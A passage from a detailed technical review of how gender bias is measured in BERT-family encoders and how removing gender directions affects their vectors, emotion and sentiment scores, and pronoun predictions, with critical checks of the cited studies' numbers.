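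Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the suffix from that of the stereotype. A method for doing so exists for languages that give every noun a gender. In Spanish, for example, *agua* ("water") is feminine, though water is not female. In *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) used such nouns to find a direction for grammatical gender in static Spanish and French vectors. They fitted it on about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two groups. They also computed the usual gender direction from pairs such as *mujer* and *hombre* ("woman" and "man").

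The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.389, so they partly overlapped. Zhou and colleagues removed the grammatical direction from the other one, which reduced its squared length by about 15%. Along the remaining direction, most nouns for objects lay near zero, and the two forms of a job word lay on opposite sides, with the feminine forms further out. Zhou and colleagues treat this imbalance as the bias, since they expect *enfermera* and *enfermero*, the female and male nurse, to differ in gender. Unlike the Dutch score, their measure uses an explicit anchor point, which can be the origin or the vector of the English word "nurse" in a shared space.

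Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, extended the idea to BERT-type encoders for Spanish and French. They placed about 6,000 nouns for objects in each language in simple template sentences, and took the difference between the masculine and feminine means in the last layer as the grammatical direction. Removing it closed 96% to 99% of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns but left 76% to 92% of the gap between paired job words such as *actor* and *actriz*. (One of their formulas measures what is left along the removed direction itself, where it would always be zero. The results make sense only if they measured both gaps along a separate direction based on male and female words, as another passage indicates.)

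Grammatical gender and the gender of people are thus largely separable in these encoders. But *actriz* means a female actor, so the remaining gap is mostly factual gender. The plumber test requires separating meaning from stereotype, whereas this experiment only separates grammar from meaning. The method also cannot be transferred directly to Dutch, which does not mark its nouns for objects as masculine or feminine in this way. Klein and colleagues instead propose invented job words, such as *blorateur* and *bloratrice*, which have different suffixes but no associated stereotype.

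Grammar can also overwhelm measurements of a model's output. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (Bartl, Nissim and Gatt, 2020) masked the person in sentences such as "My mother is a firefighter" and compared the probability BERT gave "mother" when the job was visible with the probability when the job was masked too. The score is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, so zero means that the job made no difference. In English, jobs held mostly by women had an average score of 0.50 for female person words and −0.68 for male ones. Jobs held mostly by men averaged −0.83 for female words and 0.16 for male ones, which fits the expected stereotype.

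In a German BERT, the scores were about 2.1 for female and 1.4 for male person words, whether women, men or neither dominated the job. A score of 2.1 means the job word made the person word about eight times as likely. The German job words agreed in gender with the person, so the ending of *Feuerwehrfrau* ("female firefighter") revealed that the person was a woman. Bartl and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't capture social bias in German. The Dutch test also includes women described with unmarked job words, and in those sentences the match fell to 9%.

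The same problem affects comparisons between languages. *Bias Beyond English* (2025) found stronger gender bias in Russian than in the other languages it tested, and no clear pattern in Thai or Indonesian. It attributes the difference to Russian inflection, in which even past-tense verbs show the subject's gender. Inflection may well reinforce stereotypes, but the German result suggests that it can also raise a bias score without any stereotype. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) found that grammar had the larger effect in static vectors, and that reducing the corpus's words to their dictionary forms might weaken both effects. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) calls it infeasible to separate the different kinds of gender completely.

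### Could the sentence's gender be somewhere else?

Klein and colleagues tested a single direction, fitted on words such as "mother" and "king". The subject's gender could affect the job word's vector along a different direction. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, found signs of this in ELMo, a predecessor of BERT built from LSTMs. They took 400 sentences that contained a gendered word, swapped its gender, and applied PCA to the changes in the vectors of job words. Of the two main axes, one separated sentences about men from sentences about women, and the other separated jobs such as lawyer from jobs such as nurse. This interpretation of the axes relies on a plot of selected examples, but it suggests a plausible alternative explanation for the Dutch result. The direction that Klein and colleagues tested may lie mainly along the job axis and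 largely miss the context axis.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict a person's gender from the vector of the job word in sentences such as "the engineer went back to her home". It was right for 95.1% of men and 80.6% of women, so the rest of the sentence did affect the job word's vector. Their classifier could draw curved boundaries and was trained on job words, while the Dutch one was linear and was trained without them. Training a classifier on Dutch job words with known referents would show whether the Dutch BERT lacks this information or holds it elsewhere.

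Even if the job word's vector doesn't encode the subject's gender, BERT may still have access to it. The vector for "woman" remains available in every layer, and BERT can use it through attention when it fills in a later pronoun. Since "is a plumber" describes the subject, there is no obvious need to store the subject's gender a second time. Testing whether the stereotype prevails would require masking a pronoun in a following clause and checking whether BERT predicts "she". Klein and colleagues did not measure BERT's output, so they limit their conclusions to the vectors.

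A system can still make stereotyped errors when a job word's vector contains the right gender. Zhao and colleagues tested a system that used ELMo to decide which person a pronoun refers to. On sentences that required an understanding of the situation, its F1 score was 79.1 when the correct answer fitted the stereotype and 49.5 when it did not. The pronoun's gender should not have affected the answer.

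The LSTM study did connect word vectors to the network's output. At the end of training, the gender scores of job words correlated at about 0.6 with a bias measure based on the network's sentence vectors. That measure compared, for example, how similar "A nurse is playing the guitar" was to the same sentence about a man and about a woman. Removing gender from the input vectors reduced the measured bias, which supports a causal link in that network. No comparable test exists for the Dutch BERT.

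Its size and single training run also limit what it can show about BERT in general. A job word that is rare in 26 million words of fiction and other books had little chance to appear with both male and female subjects, and a model trained on billions of words might respond to the subject more strongly. Results can also differ between training runs. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared copies of BERT that differed only in the random choices made during pretraining. A measure of gender bias in resolving pronouns averaged 0.45, with a variation of 0.11 between copies, and most of this variation came from pretraining rather than the later training on the task.

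Not every recent model has a male default. Gadhia (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked OLMo 3, a text-writing model, for stories about people described only by their job and education. The characters were female more often than American workforce figures would suggest, except in heavily male-dominated jobs. Each stage of training after pretraining increased the odds of a female character.

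## Does removing the directions change emotion and sentiment scores?

In a 2021 study in *Cognitive Computation*, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained small networks to score the emotion in a text from BERT's [CLS] vector, then checked whether the scores changed when they replaced "he" with "she". For most emotions, the networks consistently gave one gender higher scores. After the researchers removed one gender direction from each layer of BERT and retrained the networks, this pattern became much weaker or disappeared. The results suggest that gender directions influence predictions, but the study lacks some of the controls needed to attribute the whole change to gender.

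### The test sentences

The training data were tweets that human annotators had labelled for a 2018 competition on emotion in tweets. Each tweet had a score from 0 to 1, either for the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness, or for sentiment, with 1 the most positive sentiment. Bhardwaj and colleagues kept BERT frozen and trained a separate network for each of the five scores, once on vectors from layer 11 and once on vectors from layer 12.

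To test for gender bias, they used the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad had built for the same competition (*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, 2018). It contains 8,640 short English sentences made from 11 templates. A typical pair is "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". Each sentence refers to a person either by a phrase from one of ten pairs, such as "my wife" and "my husband", or by one of 40 first names. Half of the names are female, and half of each gender's names are common among African Americans and the rest among European Americans.

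Bhardwaj and colleagues used the seven templates that contain an emotion word. Each combination of template and emotion word gives 11 comparisons, ten from the pairs of phrases and one between the average scores for the female and male names. With five words per emotion, the seven templates give 385 female–male pairs for each emotion.

Names therefore appear in two thirds of the sentences but account for only one in 11 comparisons, so the results mostly concern phrases such as "my aunt" and "my uncle". Several of these word pairs also helped to define the gender directions. Separate results for the names would therefore have been a more independent check, but the study doesn't give any.

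It also leaves out the four templates without emotion words, such as "I talked to my sister yesterday". In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's results, the gaps between genders tended to be larger on these neutral sentences.

The corpus rests on the assumption that a fair system would give both sentences of a pair the same score. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes the corpus as a stress test rather than a reflection of a real population. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) defends a similar standard for image captions, arguing that there is no objective distribution of emotions by gender to use instead. Equality seems a reasonable standard for sentences that differ only in the person mentioned.

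### One direction per layer

The directions come from the two definition sentences. Bhardwaj and colleagues define gender separability as the share of test words that fall on the correct side of a direction's cut-off. The test list had 595 male and 404 female words, so calling every word male would score 59.6%. The high scores of the main directions should be compared with that baseline.

They also computed the cosine similarity between the main direction at layer 0 and the main direction at each later layer. The similarity was high, which they take to mean that most gender information passes up from layer 0 and that later layers add little. BERT's design makes high similarity more likely, because each layer adds its results to the vectors it receives.

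The second axis, which overlaps with the layer 0 direction in the middle layers, is not removed. A layer's two axes are at right angles, so the squares of their cosines with any third direction add up to at most 1. If the first axis has a cosine of 0.8 with the layer 0 direction, the second can have a cosine of at most 0.6. When both axes are similar to the layer 0 direction, each contains part of it, and removing only the first leaves the second's part behind.

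Their reason for removing only one direction per layer is that removing many could damage other information. The algorithm finds the directions from the bottom of the network upwards:

1. Compute the layer 0 vectors of both definition sentences and apply PCA to their differences. The first axis is P₀.
2. Remove P₀ from all vectors of both sentences and pass the results to layer 1.
3. Find P₁ from the output of layer 1 in the same way, remove it, pass the results to layer 2, and continue up to layer 12.

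This produces 13 directions. When the modified model processes a new text, at each layer it removes that layer's direction from the vector of every word piece, including [CLS].

The later directions were much less similar to P₀ than those computed independently for each layer. This is plausible, since P₀ has been removed from the vectors that reach layer 1. But if P₀ had contained everything that distinguished the two sentences, they would have become identical after step 2, and all later differences would have been zero. So the later directions depend on what still distinguishes "aunt" from "uncle" without P₀, which may include things other than gender, such as how common each word is. The separability results can't rule this out because they concern the independently computed directions.

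### Emotion scores before and after removal

The table shows the results for layer 12. "F" is the number of pairs in which the female sentence scored higher, and "M" is the number in which the male sentence did. The average gap is the female score minus the male score, calculated from these counts and the study's average for each group of pairs.

| Emotion | F / M before | F / M after | Average gap before | Average gap after | Correlation with human scores |
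|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 92 / 291 | 197 / 177 | −0.021 | 0.001 | 0.666 → 0.660 |
| Fear | 177 / 204 | 175 / 199 | −0.004 | −0.001 | 0.581 → 0.593 |
| Sadness | 339 / 44 | 243 / 128 | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.615 → 0.604 |
| Anger | 18 / 366 | 161 / 212 | −0.030 | −0.003 | 0.627 → 0.626 |

Removing the directions eliminated a strong preference for men in the joy scores and made the one in the anger scores much weaker. A preference for women remained in the sadness scores, which were higher for women in 243 of the 385 pairs. The fear scores showed little preference before the removal, and their counts hardly changed.

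Bhardwaj and colleagues report the average gap separately for pairs in which the female score was higher and pairs in which the male score was higher. For joy, both averages fell by about 64%, from 0.040 to 0.014. For anger, the average for pairs with a higher female score rose by 63.5%, from 0.0074 to 0.0121, even though the overall gap shrank to about a tenth of its size. The averages before and after the removal describe largely different sentences, because the female score was higher in only 18 pairs before and in 161 afterwards.

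The size of the gaps can also mislead because a system's scores can change considerably with gendered words without consistently favouring one gender. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found this pattern when they tested 219 competition entries. Among the anger systems, those with no significant preference for either gender had average gaps of about 0.04 in both directions, while those with a significant preference had average gaps below 0.02.

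The networks remained about as accurate after the removal. The largest change in correlation, for joy at layer 11, was from 0.580 to 0.557. But correlation ignores scale, so if the new networks gave less varied scores, all gaps would shrink while the correlation stayed the same. The counts are more convincing evidence, because multiplying all scores by the same positive number doesn't change which of two scores is higher. The imbalance in the counts shrank in all 16 comparisons, which cover both layers and both the emotion and the sentiment scores.

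### Sentiment scores reverse between layers

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the sentiment network on the sentences for all four emotions. The table again gives the number of pairs in which the female sentence scored higher and the number in which the male sentence did. A higher score here means a more positive sentiment.

| Sentences about | Layer 11 before | Layer 11 after | Layer 12 before | Layer 12 after |
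|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 328 / 55 | 188 / 186 | 62 / 322 | 227 / 147 |
| Fear | 335 / 45 | 194 / 172 | 105 / 276 | 207 / 165 |
| Sadness | 283 / 85 | 202 / 173 | 106 / 274 | 209 / 162 |
| Anger | 269 / 109 | 217 / 155 | 126 / 258 | 229 / 148 |

According to the study's text, the sentiment model for the last layer scores women higher, but in all four groups of sentences, men scored higher in more pairs than women did. The text may refer to the sizes of the gaps, because for fear, sadness and anger the average gap was slightly larger in pairs where women scored higher. But there were far fewer such pairs, so men scored higher on average in every group.

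At layer 11, by contrast, women scored higher in every group. Joy intensity showed the same reversal. Women scored higher in 310 pairs and men in 74 at layer 11, compared with 92 and 291 at layer 12. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that the bias depends on the layer.

The formula for linear predictors can help explain the reversal, because the gap also depends on w·b, the predictor's weight along the gender direction. Even if BERT separates male from female sentences equally well at both layers, the gap will reverse if w·b changes sign. The networks are not linear, but they also learn how to use the gender information in the vectors. A reversal between neighbouring layers makes it hard to describe BERT itself as biased towards men or women in sentiment. The study gives only one result per layer, so the reversal could also be partly due to chance differences between training runs.

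### How far the gender direction explains the change

Bhardwaj and colleagues call the original gaps significant, but they report only that the p-value was at most 0.20 for joy, fear and sadness at layer 12 and for joy, sadness and anger at layer 11. Kiritchenko and Mohammad required a p-value below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001, to allow for the number of tests they ran.

The reported p-values don't fit the counts well. For sadness at layer 12, the study reports a p-value of at least 0.70 after the removal, which would mean no sign of a difference, yet women scored higher in 243 pairs and men in 128. The study says it used a paired t-test, which compares the average gap with the variation among the gaps. With 385 pairs and an average gap of 0.008, a p-value of 0.70 would require the gaps to have a standard deviation of about 0.4, but their average size, ignoring sign, was only 0.014. The p-values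 therefore probably come from some other calculation, and they are a poor guide to how much preference existed before or after the removal.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained new networks on the modified vectors instead of reusing the old ones. A developer would do the same in practice, and the new networks could use any gender information that remained, so the small gaps are encouraging. However, the comparison changes both the vectors and the networks' weights, which makes it harder to tell what caused any change in the scores. Training several networks on unmodified BERT would show how much the counts vary by chance, but the study reports no such repetitions and no control in which random directions were removed.

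The link between gender and emotion may have come from the training tweets instead of BERT, since the tweets themselves seem to link gendered words with emotions. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested a basic system that used only the individual words in the competition's training tweets, without any pretrained vectors. It tended to give male sentences higher anger, fear and sadness scores, and female sentences higher sentiment scores.

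Removing the gender direction would reduce the bias whether the stereotype came from BERT or from the tweets, because even if it came from the tweets, the network would need BERT's vectors to tell whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. The experiment therefore supports the claim that gender information in BERT's vectors affected the predictions, but it does not show that BERT was the source of the stereotype.

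It is also unclear which of the 13 removals mattered. The directions were fitted to word vectors, but the networks used the [CLS] vector, which collects information from the words through attention. The gaps may have shrunk mainly because the removals in lower layers kept gender information from reaching [CLS]. Removing the direction at layer 12 alone would have tested this.

The preprint contains the counts, gaps and p-values discussed here. The journal version's abstract repeats the preprint's claim of "great success" and adds, more cautiously, that the solution "seems promising". The journal version has five figures instead of four and cites more work on testing what information representations contain and what happens when it is removed.

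### Does the modified BERT still recognise gendered words?

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested directly whether removing the directions had taken gender out of the vectors. They gave BERT single words such as "actress" and "baron" and trained a small network with 100 hidden units to predict the word's gender. The network received either the [CLS] vector or the average of all vectors in the input. For comparison, they trained another classifier on the same words without BERT, starting from random vectors for the word pieces.

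The networks on ordinary BERT beat this baseline. On the modified BERT, their accuracy dropped markedly, falling below the baseline in the deeper layers. This is good evidence that the algorithm removed much of the gender information that such a network can learn to use from 444 training words. The networks could still predict emotion about as well as before, which makes it less likely that the removal simply ruined the vectors.

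The researchers then applied the gender classifiers to 5,701 neutral words, such as "owner", "bidder" and "genius". At layer 12, a classifier with only male and female as options labeled 85.4% of them male. The share was 71.9% with the modified BERT. The baseline without BERT split them almost evenly between the two labels.

In another version, "neutral" was a third option and the training set included 222 neutral words. The results are percentages of the misclassified words, according to the table's caption. At layer 12, 86.8% of these were labelled male, falling to 67.9% after the gender directions were removed. Most of the errors were therefore towards "male", but the percentages don't show how many neutral words the classifier got wrong.

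Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that even neutral words carry gender in BERT, so deleting "he" and "she" from a text would not be enough to prevent bias. The shares fell at every layer after the removal, which fits this explanation. But a male label doesn't have to reflect a stereotype. "Owner" and "bidder" resemble "actor" more than "actress", and many female words in the training list have a distinctive ending, so a classifier may learn to detect signs of female gender and label everything else male. The baseline's even split is some evidence against this, because the baseline had access to the same word pieces, though it had to learn their meaning from very few examples.

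### Fine-tuned sentiment classifiers

Many real systems fine-tune BERT instead of leaving it frozen. Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, used a collection of 50,000 film reviews to fine-tune and test seven models from the BERT family that classify reviews as positive or negative. They made two copies of each test review, one with all the gendered words on a list made male and the other with them all made female. They measured bias as the average score of the male copies minus that of the female copies, with scores ranging from 0 to 1.

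Unlike the Equity Evaluation Corpus, this test uses real texts, and they are much longer. The researchers used three word lists: one with five pairs of pronouns, one with 17 pairs of mostly family words, and one with 341 pairs of all kinds. They trained on the reviews unchanged, with the listed words removed, or with both a male and a female copy of each review.

Of the 63 combinations of model, word list and training data, 57 showed a statistically significant bias. The male copies scored higher in 41 of these and the female copies in 16. The average absolute gap was tiny, between 0.0016 and 0.0172, and never above 0.006 for BERT-base. With so many reviews, even a very small consistent difference is significant, as Jentzsch and Turan acknowledge. A gap of this size would change a review's label only if its score was already close to the cut-off.

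They conclude that the bias comes mainly from pretraining. Removing gendered words from the training reviews made little difference, but the choice of model mattered a lot. Compared with BERT and RoBERTa, the gaps were about half as large in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and about twice as large in ALBERT, another BERT variant. Within each model family, larger models had larger gaps.

The results for the balanced training data fit this conclusion less well. Six combinations showed no significant bias. The paper names five of them, and all five used balanced reviews. In RoBERTa-base, the average gap was 0.0016 to 0.0020 with the original reviews and 0.0002 or less with balanced ones. The average size of the gaps, ignoring sign, changed much less. So pretraining may determine how strongly a classifier reacts to gendered words, while the fine-tuning data may influence whether it consistently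 favours one gender. The balanced training set was also twice as large, which could have contributed to the difference.

Jentzsch and Turan did not remove gender directions. They suggest repeating their experiment with a debiased BERT, which would show whether the effect Bhardwaj and colleagues found also occurs when fine-tuning can change the vectors again.

### Bias that depends on the writer

Both kinds of test change the gender of the person in the text. A classifier can also treat texts differently depending on who wrote them. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues examined this in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026), using 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social media platform where users label their own moods. They tested five classifiers of the same general type as BERT, including versions of RoBERTa, as well as three word-list methods and nine models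 that generate text.

The classifiers made more errors on posts by men. For the first two groups of methods, the researchers compared how often a classifier labeled a negative post positive, or the reverse, for men and for women. The error rate was significantly higher for men in 115 of 144 combinations of method and mood, and never significantly higher for women. The text-writing models showed the same pattern.

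Such differences can distort research on public mood. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of the sad posts by women and 30% of those by men. If both groups are equally sad, it will detect sadness 14% more often among the women (0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.14). Smirnov and colleagues calculated that gender composition alone could produce a difference of more than 10% in 48% of the combinations of method and mood.

The classifiers received no information about the writers' gender, and neither did the human readers of a smaller dataset of 1,001 descriptions of emotional events. These readers also misjudged men more often, in 27.8% of cases compared with 23.6% for women. The gap may therefore come partly from how men write about emotions, or from the human labels that classifiers learn from. A direction fitted to words such as "she" and "he" may not capture such differences in style, so there is little reason to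 expect removing it to close the gap.

Researchers also use encoder-based sentiment classifiers to measure bias in other models. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) uses one built on RoBERTa to check whether text-generating models write equally positive text about people of different genders. If the classifier itself reacts to gendered words, its bias affects the result. To test for this, the study repeated the measurement with VADER, which scores sentiment using word lists and rules, and found that the models with high scores still did well.

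Researchers have also applied the Equity Evaluation Corpus directly to text-writing models. In *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025), a model with 1.1 billion weights gave sentences with the word "displeasing" an average anger score of 67.1 when they were about men and 43.5 when they were about women. For seven other anger words, nearly all the gaps in the four models tested were below six points. The models' answers were partly random, so chance may explain some of these gaps.

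## Does removing the directions change the words BERT predicts?

The emotion experiments left it unclear whether a stereotype came from BERT or from the tweets used to train the scoring networks. BERT's own word predictions avoid this problem because both the vectors and the output layer that turns them into words were learned in pretraining. In "___ is a professor", BERT-base gives "he" a probability of 0.84 and "she" 0.13. After Liang and colleagues removed a gender direction from every layer, the probabilities were 0.53 and 0.37. Removal therefore changes BERT's predictions, but the gap between two pronouns can also shrink if damage to the model makes both improbable.

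### Measuring a stereotype with a blank

The usual measure is the natural logarithm of the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". A value of zero means the two words are equally likely. The value for the professor is 1.86, so "he" is more than six times as likely as "she".

Part of this preference has little to do with professors, because BERT tends to predict "he" even when the sentence names no job. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, correct for this with the kind of baseline that Bartl and colleagues later used, BERT's probabilities when the job is masked too ("___ is a ___"):

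score = ln [p(he | job) / p(he | no job)] − ln [p(she | job) / p(she | no job)]

Rearranging the terms gives

score = ln [p(he | job) / p(she | job)] − ln [p(he | no job) / p(she | no job)]

The last term is the same for every job in a given template, so the correction moves the zero point but leaves the differences between jobs unchanged.

Liang and colleagues report a corrected score of 0.63 for "professor" in BERT-base. The baseline must then be about 1.23, which makes "he" 3.4 times as likely as "she" when the sentence names no job. About two thirds of the apparent stereotype about professors is therefore a general preference for "he". For "nurse", the corrected score is −5.44, so the uncorrected log ratio is about −4.2, and "she" is more than 60 times as likely as "he". The uncorrected ratio better predicts what a system would write because the corrected score isolates the job's effect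 and leaves out the general preference for "he".

Kurita and colleagues compared their score, which uses BERT's word predictions, with a test based on the cosine similarity of BERT's vectors. They looked for five associations known from psychology, such as men with careers and women with families. The cosine test detected none of them at the 1% significance level, while the word predictions showed all five. BERT's output can therefore be biased even when a test of its vectors detects no bias.

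They also found that BERT associated 88.5% of 1,000 highly paid job titles more strongly with "he" than with "she". But the share was 80.0% for positive character traits and 78.9% for negative ones. Such similar figures for opposite traits suggest that a score of zero is not neutral even after the correction. A sentence with two blanks may be a poor baseline for one with a visible adjective.

The link to practical tasks is weaker. Kurita and colleagues trained a small network on BERT's vectors to decide which of two people, if either, a pronoun refers to. In the balanced training data, about 10% of the pronouns of each gender referred to neither person. The network gave "neither" an average probability of 13.9% for female pronouns and 11.5% for male ones. The probability for female pronouns tended to be higher in passages on topics that the template score linked to men, but the rank correlation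 was only 0.207. Kurita and colleagues call the two kinds of bias highly correlated in their introduction, which overstates this result.

### How strong is the preference in current encoders?

In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) measured seven models from the BERT family, using 60 occupations in 51 sentences such as "___ dreams of being a good engineer". For each occupation, they averaged the log ratio over the sentences and took the absolute value, then averaged these values over all occupations. The logarithms are base 2, so a score of 1 means that one pronoun is typically twice as likely as the other.

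| Model | "he" and "she" | "his" and "her" |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1.27 | 2.51 |
| BERT-large | 1.98 | 2.55 |
| DistilBERT | 0.63 | 2.09 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.79 | 1.81 |
| ALBERT-base | 0.62 | 2.58 |
| ALBERT-large | 0.25 | 2.26 |

The models are hard to rank from these figures. ALBERT-large has by far the lowest score for "he" and "she", a typical ratio of about 1.2, but in the sentences with "his" and "her" one word is almost five times as likely as the other. Model size also has no consistent effect. For "he" and "she", the larger BERT has a higher score than the smaller one, while the larger RoBERTa and ALBERT have lower scores than their smaller versions.

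The scores don't correct for a general preference for male words, and they depend heavily on the sentences used. BERT-base's score of 1.27 is 0.88 in natural logarithms, less than half the 1.98 that Liang and colleagues found for the same model using a different sentence and different occupations. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022), which examines several scores, including the one by Kurita and colleagues, criticizes template measures in general. Template measures are safer for comparing a model before and after a change, using the same sentences, than for measuring how biased a model is.

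Hossain and colleagues made such a comparison themselves. They continued BERT's pretraining on several thousand news sentences, each paired with a gender-swapped copy. BERT-base's score for "he" and "she" fell from 1.27 to 0.08, and its accuracy in classifying the sentiment of film reviews hardly changed. But every training sentence mentioned one of the 60 test occupations, so it isn't clear how far the effect extends to other jobs.

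### Removal at every layer

In a 2020 experiment, Liang and colleagues left BERT's weights unchanged. They put 320 occupations from the 2016 study of word vectors into sentences such as "___ is a professor". They measured the gap as the absolute log ratio, averaged over the occupations. Like the 2025 scores, it has no baseline correction.

They compared three kinds of removal. DensRay gives one direction per layer, as does the principal-component method, which takes the main axis of the gendered words. The third kind uses conceptors, matrices that shrink many axes at once instead of deleting one. If the gendered words have an average squared coordinate of s along a principal axis, the conceptor method multiplies that coordinate by

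1 / (1 + α²s)

where α controls how strong the shrinking is. Axes along which the words vary a lot shrink most, whether or not they have to do with gender. In the earlier example with six points, s is 10.7 for the unrelated horizontal coordinate and 1 for gender. With α = 1, the method keeps only 9% of the horizontal coordinate but half of the gender coordinate. Like the principal-component method, it can therefore remove mostly the wrong information.

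The table shows the results for BERT-base. Perplexity is roughly how many equally likely candidates the model's predictions leave for each hidden word, so lower is better. The last column is the average score on six language tasks from the GLUE benchmark.

| Removal | p(he) | p(she) | Sum | Average gap | Perplexity | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 1.98 | 3.77 | 70.78 |
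| DensRay | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 3.81 | 70.75 |
| Principal component | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 3.95 | 70.37 |
| Conceptors | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 4.46 | 70.18 |

With DensRay, the more likely pronoun typically went from being seven times as likely as the other to 1.4 times as likely. This result is not quite comparable with the one for conceptors, because Liang and colleagues applied conceptors only to the last layer. Using them at every layer made BERT's word predictions extremely poor.

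The gap has no baseline correction, so it reflects BERT's general preference for "he" as well as differences between occupations. The published figures show that DensRay reduced those differences and did not just remove the general preference. The standard deviation of the unsigned gaps was 1.39 before removal, and the signed log ratios must vary at least as much. After removal, the average gap was 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so the signed log ratios had a standard deviation of at most √(0.36² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.37. The spread between occupations therefore fell by more than 70%, with or without the baseline correction.

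The methods ranked in the same order on BERT-large. Its gap fell from 1.82 to 0.49 with DensRay, to 0.69 with the principal-component method and to 1.03 with conceptors. No method was consistently best on cosine-based association tests, though the principal-component method was best most often. Liang and colleagues also tried setting the gender component to its average among the training words instead of zero, but this worked less well.

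DensRay reduced BERT's measured performance only slightly. Perplexity rose by about 1% in BERT-base and 2% in BERT-large (from 3.29 to 3.35), and the average score on the language tasks fell by 0.03 points in BERT-base and 0.88 points in BERT-large. The BERT-base average understates the losses on the other tasks because scores rose on WNLI, a task so small that a single answer shifts the score by 1.4 points. Without WNLI, the average falls from 74.5 to 74.2 with DensRay, 73.2 with the principal-component method and 73.0 with conceptors.

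### What a small gap can hide

Conceptors produced the smallest gap between "he" and "she" for "professor", a log ratio of 0.20 compared with DensRay's 0.36. But they left "he" at 0.28 and "she" at 0.23, which add up to only 0.51, down from 0.97, so nearly half of the total probability went to other words. The log ratio doesn't reflect this loss, because it would be the same if the probabilities were 0.0028 and 0.0023. Liang and colleagues therefore also report the sum, and treat its fall as a sign that the model has lost part of its ability to predict a pronoun there.

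The unsigned gap also does not show that the preferred pronoun changed. The principal-component method left "he" at 0.37 and "she" at 0.55, reversing the original preference for "he" in this sentence.

Later work accounts for the first problem in its measures. In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) change a model's weights to balance its predictions of "he" and "she". They choose among possible changes using a score that is high only if the two pronouns are about equally likely, both remain probable, and the model still predicts other words well. Across seven models, they also compare this approach with several ways of removing directions, and find that no method eliminates bias on every measure.

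The same difficulty affects StereoSet, a collection of sentences that each have a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and a meaningless completion. A model's stereotype score is the percentage of examples in which it gives the stereotypical completion a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one. The ideal score is 50%, but a model that chose at random would also score 50%. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) found that one method of repeatedly removing gender directions lowered BERT's score from 60.28% to 57.25%, while another projection method lowered it only to 59.37%. Across the techniques they tested, lower bias scores often came with worse language modelling, which made it hard to tell whether the bias itself had decreased. The models still did nearly as well on tasks they were fine-tuned for, so good results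 on such tasks are weak evidence that the word predictions are intact.

Removing the directions could damage the model's predictions even if the sum stays stable. A model that could no longer distinguish "he" from "she" would have a gap of zero and a high sum, but it would fail on "My sister said that ___ is a professor", where only one of the pronouns fits. The 320 templates contain no sentences of this kind, and the damage could easily have too little effect on perplexity to be noticed. Suppose that 1% of the hidden words are "he" or "she", and that removal lowers the probability of the correct pronoun from 1 to 0.5. The average loss then rises by 0.01 × ln 2, and perplexity rises from 3.77 to about 3.80, which is a smaller increase than Liang and colleagues measured. Their results show that DensRay weakens the stereotype with little harm to prediction overall, but they do not show that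 it preserves the correct use of gender.

### From English to Chinese

Liang and colleagues also tested whether directions learned from English words would work in Chinese. They used multilingual BERT, a model trained on many languages. They translated the templates and dropped duplicates, which left 302. Chinese has separate written characters for "he" and "she", though both are pronounced *tā*.

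| Templates | Sum before | Sum after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.65 | 0.46 | 1.66 | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 0.31 | 0.17 | 1.39 | 1.22 |

The gap in Chinese fell by 12%, and the combined probability of the two pronouns fell by almost half. For "is a performer", the gap fell from 0.36 to 0.02, but their combined probability also fell, from 0.40 to 0.18. Liang and colleagues conclude that English training data can effectively debias Chinese. This conclusion is too strong, because the remaining gap is large and the pronouns became much less likely. Even in English, the gap fell by just 20%, compared with 82% in the English-only model, so transfer is not the only weakness.

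*Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* helps explain why removal transfers poorly between languages. A classifier trained on English biographies identified the gender of people in French biographies with 96.0% accuracy. When the researchers removed 100 English gender directions, accuracy in English fell to chance, but a French classifier's accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.1%. A classifier can predict gender across languages using just one of the strong directions they share, but removal fails if any useful direction remains.

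*Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (Shao, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) measured a different outcome: the gap between men and women in how often multilingual BERT correctly identified their occupations from biographies. The best of three removal methods fitted on English alone reduced this gap from 27.6 to 23.1 points in German, but only from 22.8 to 22.0 in French. The paper's own method combines several languages to find directions that would not be found using only one.

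### Changing the sentence instead of the vector

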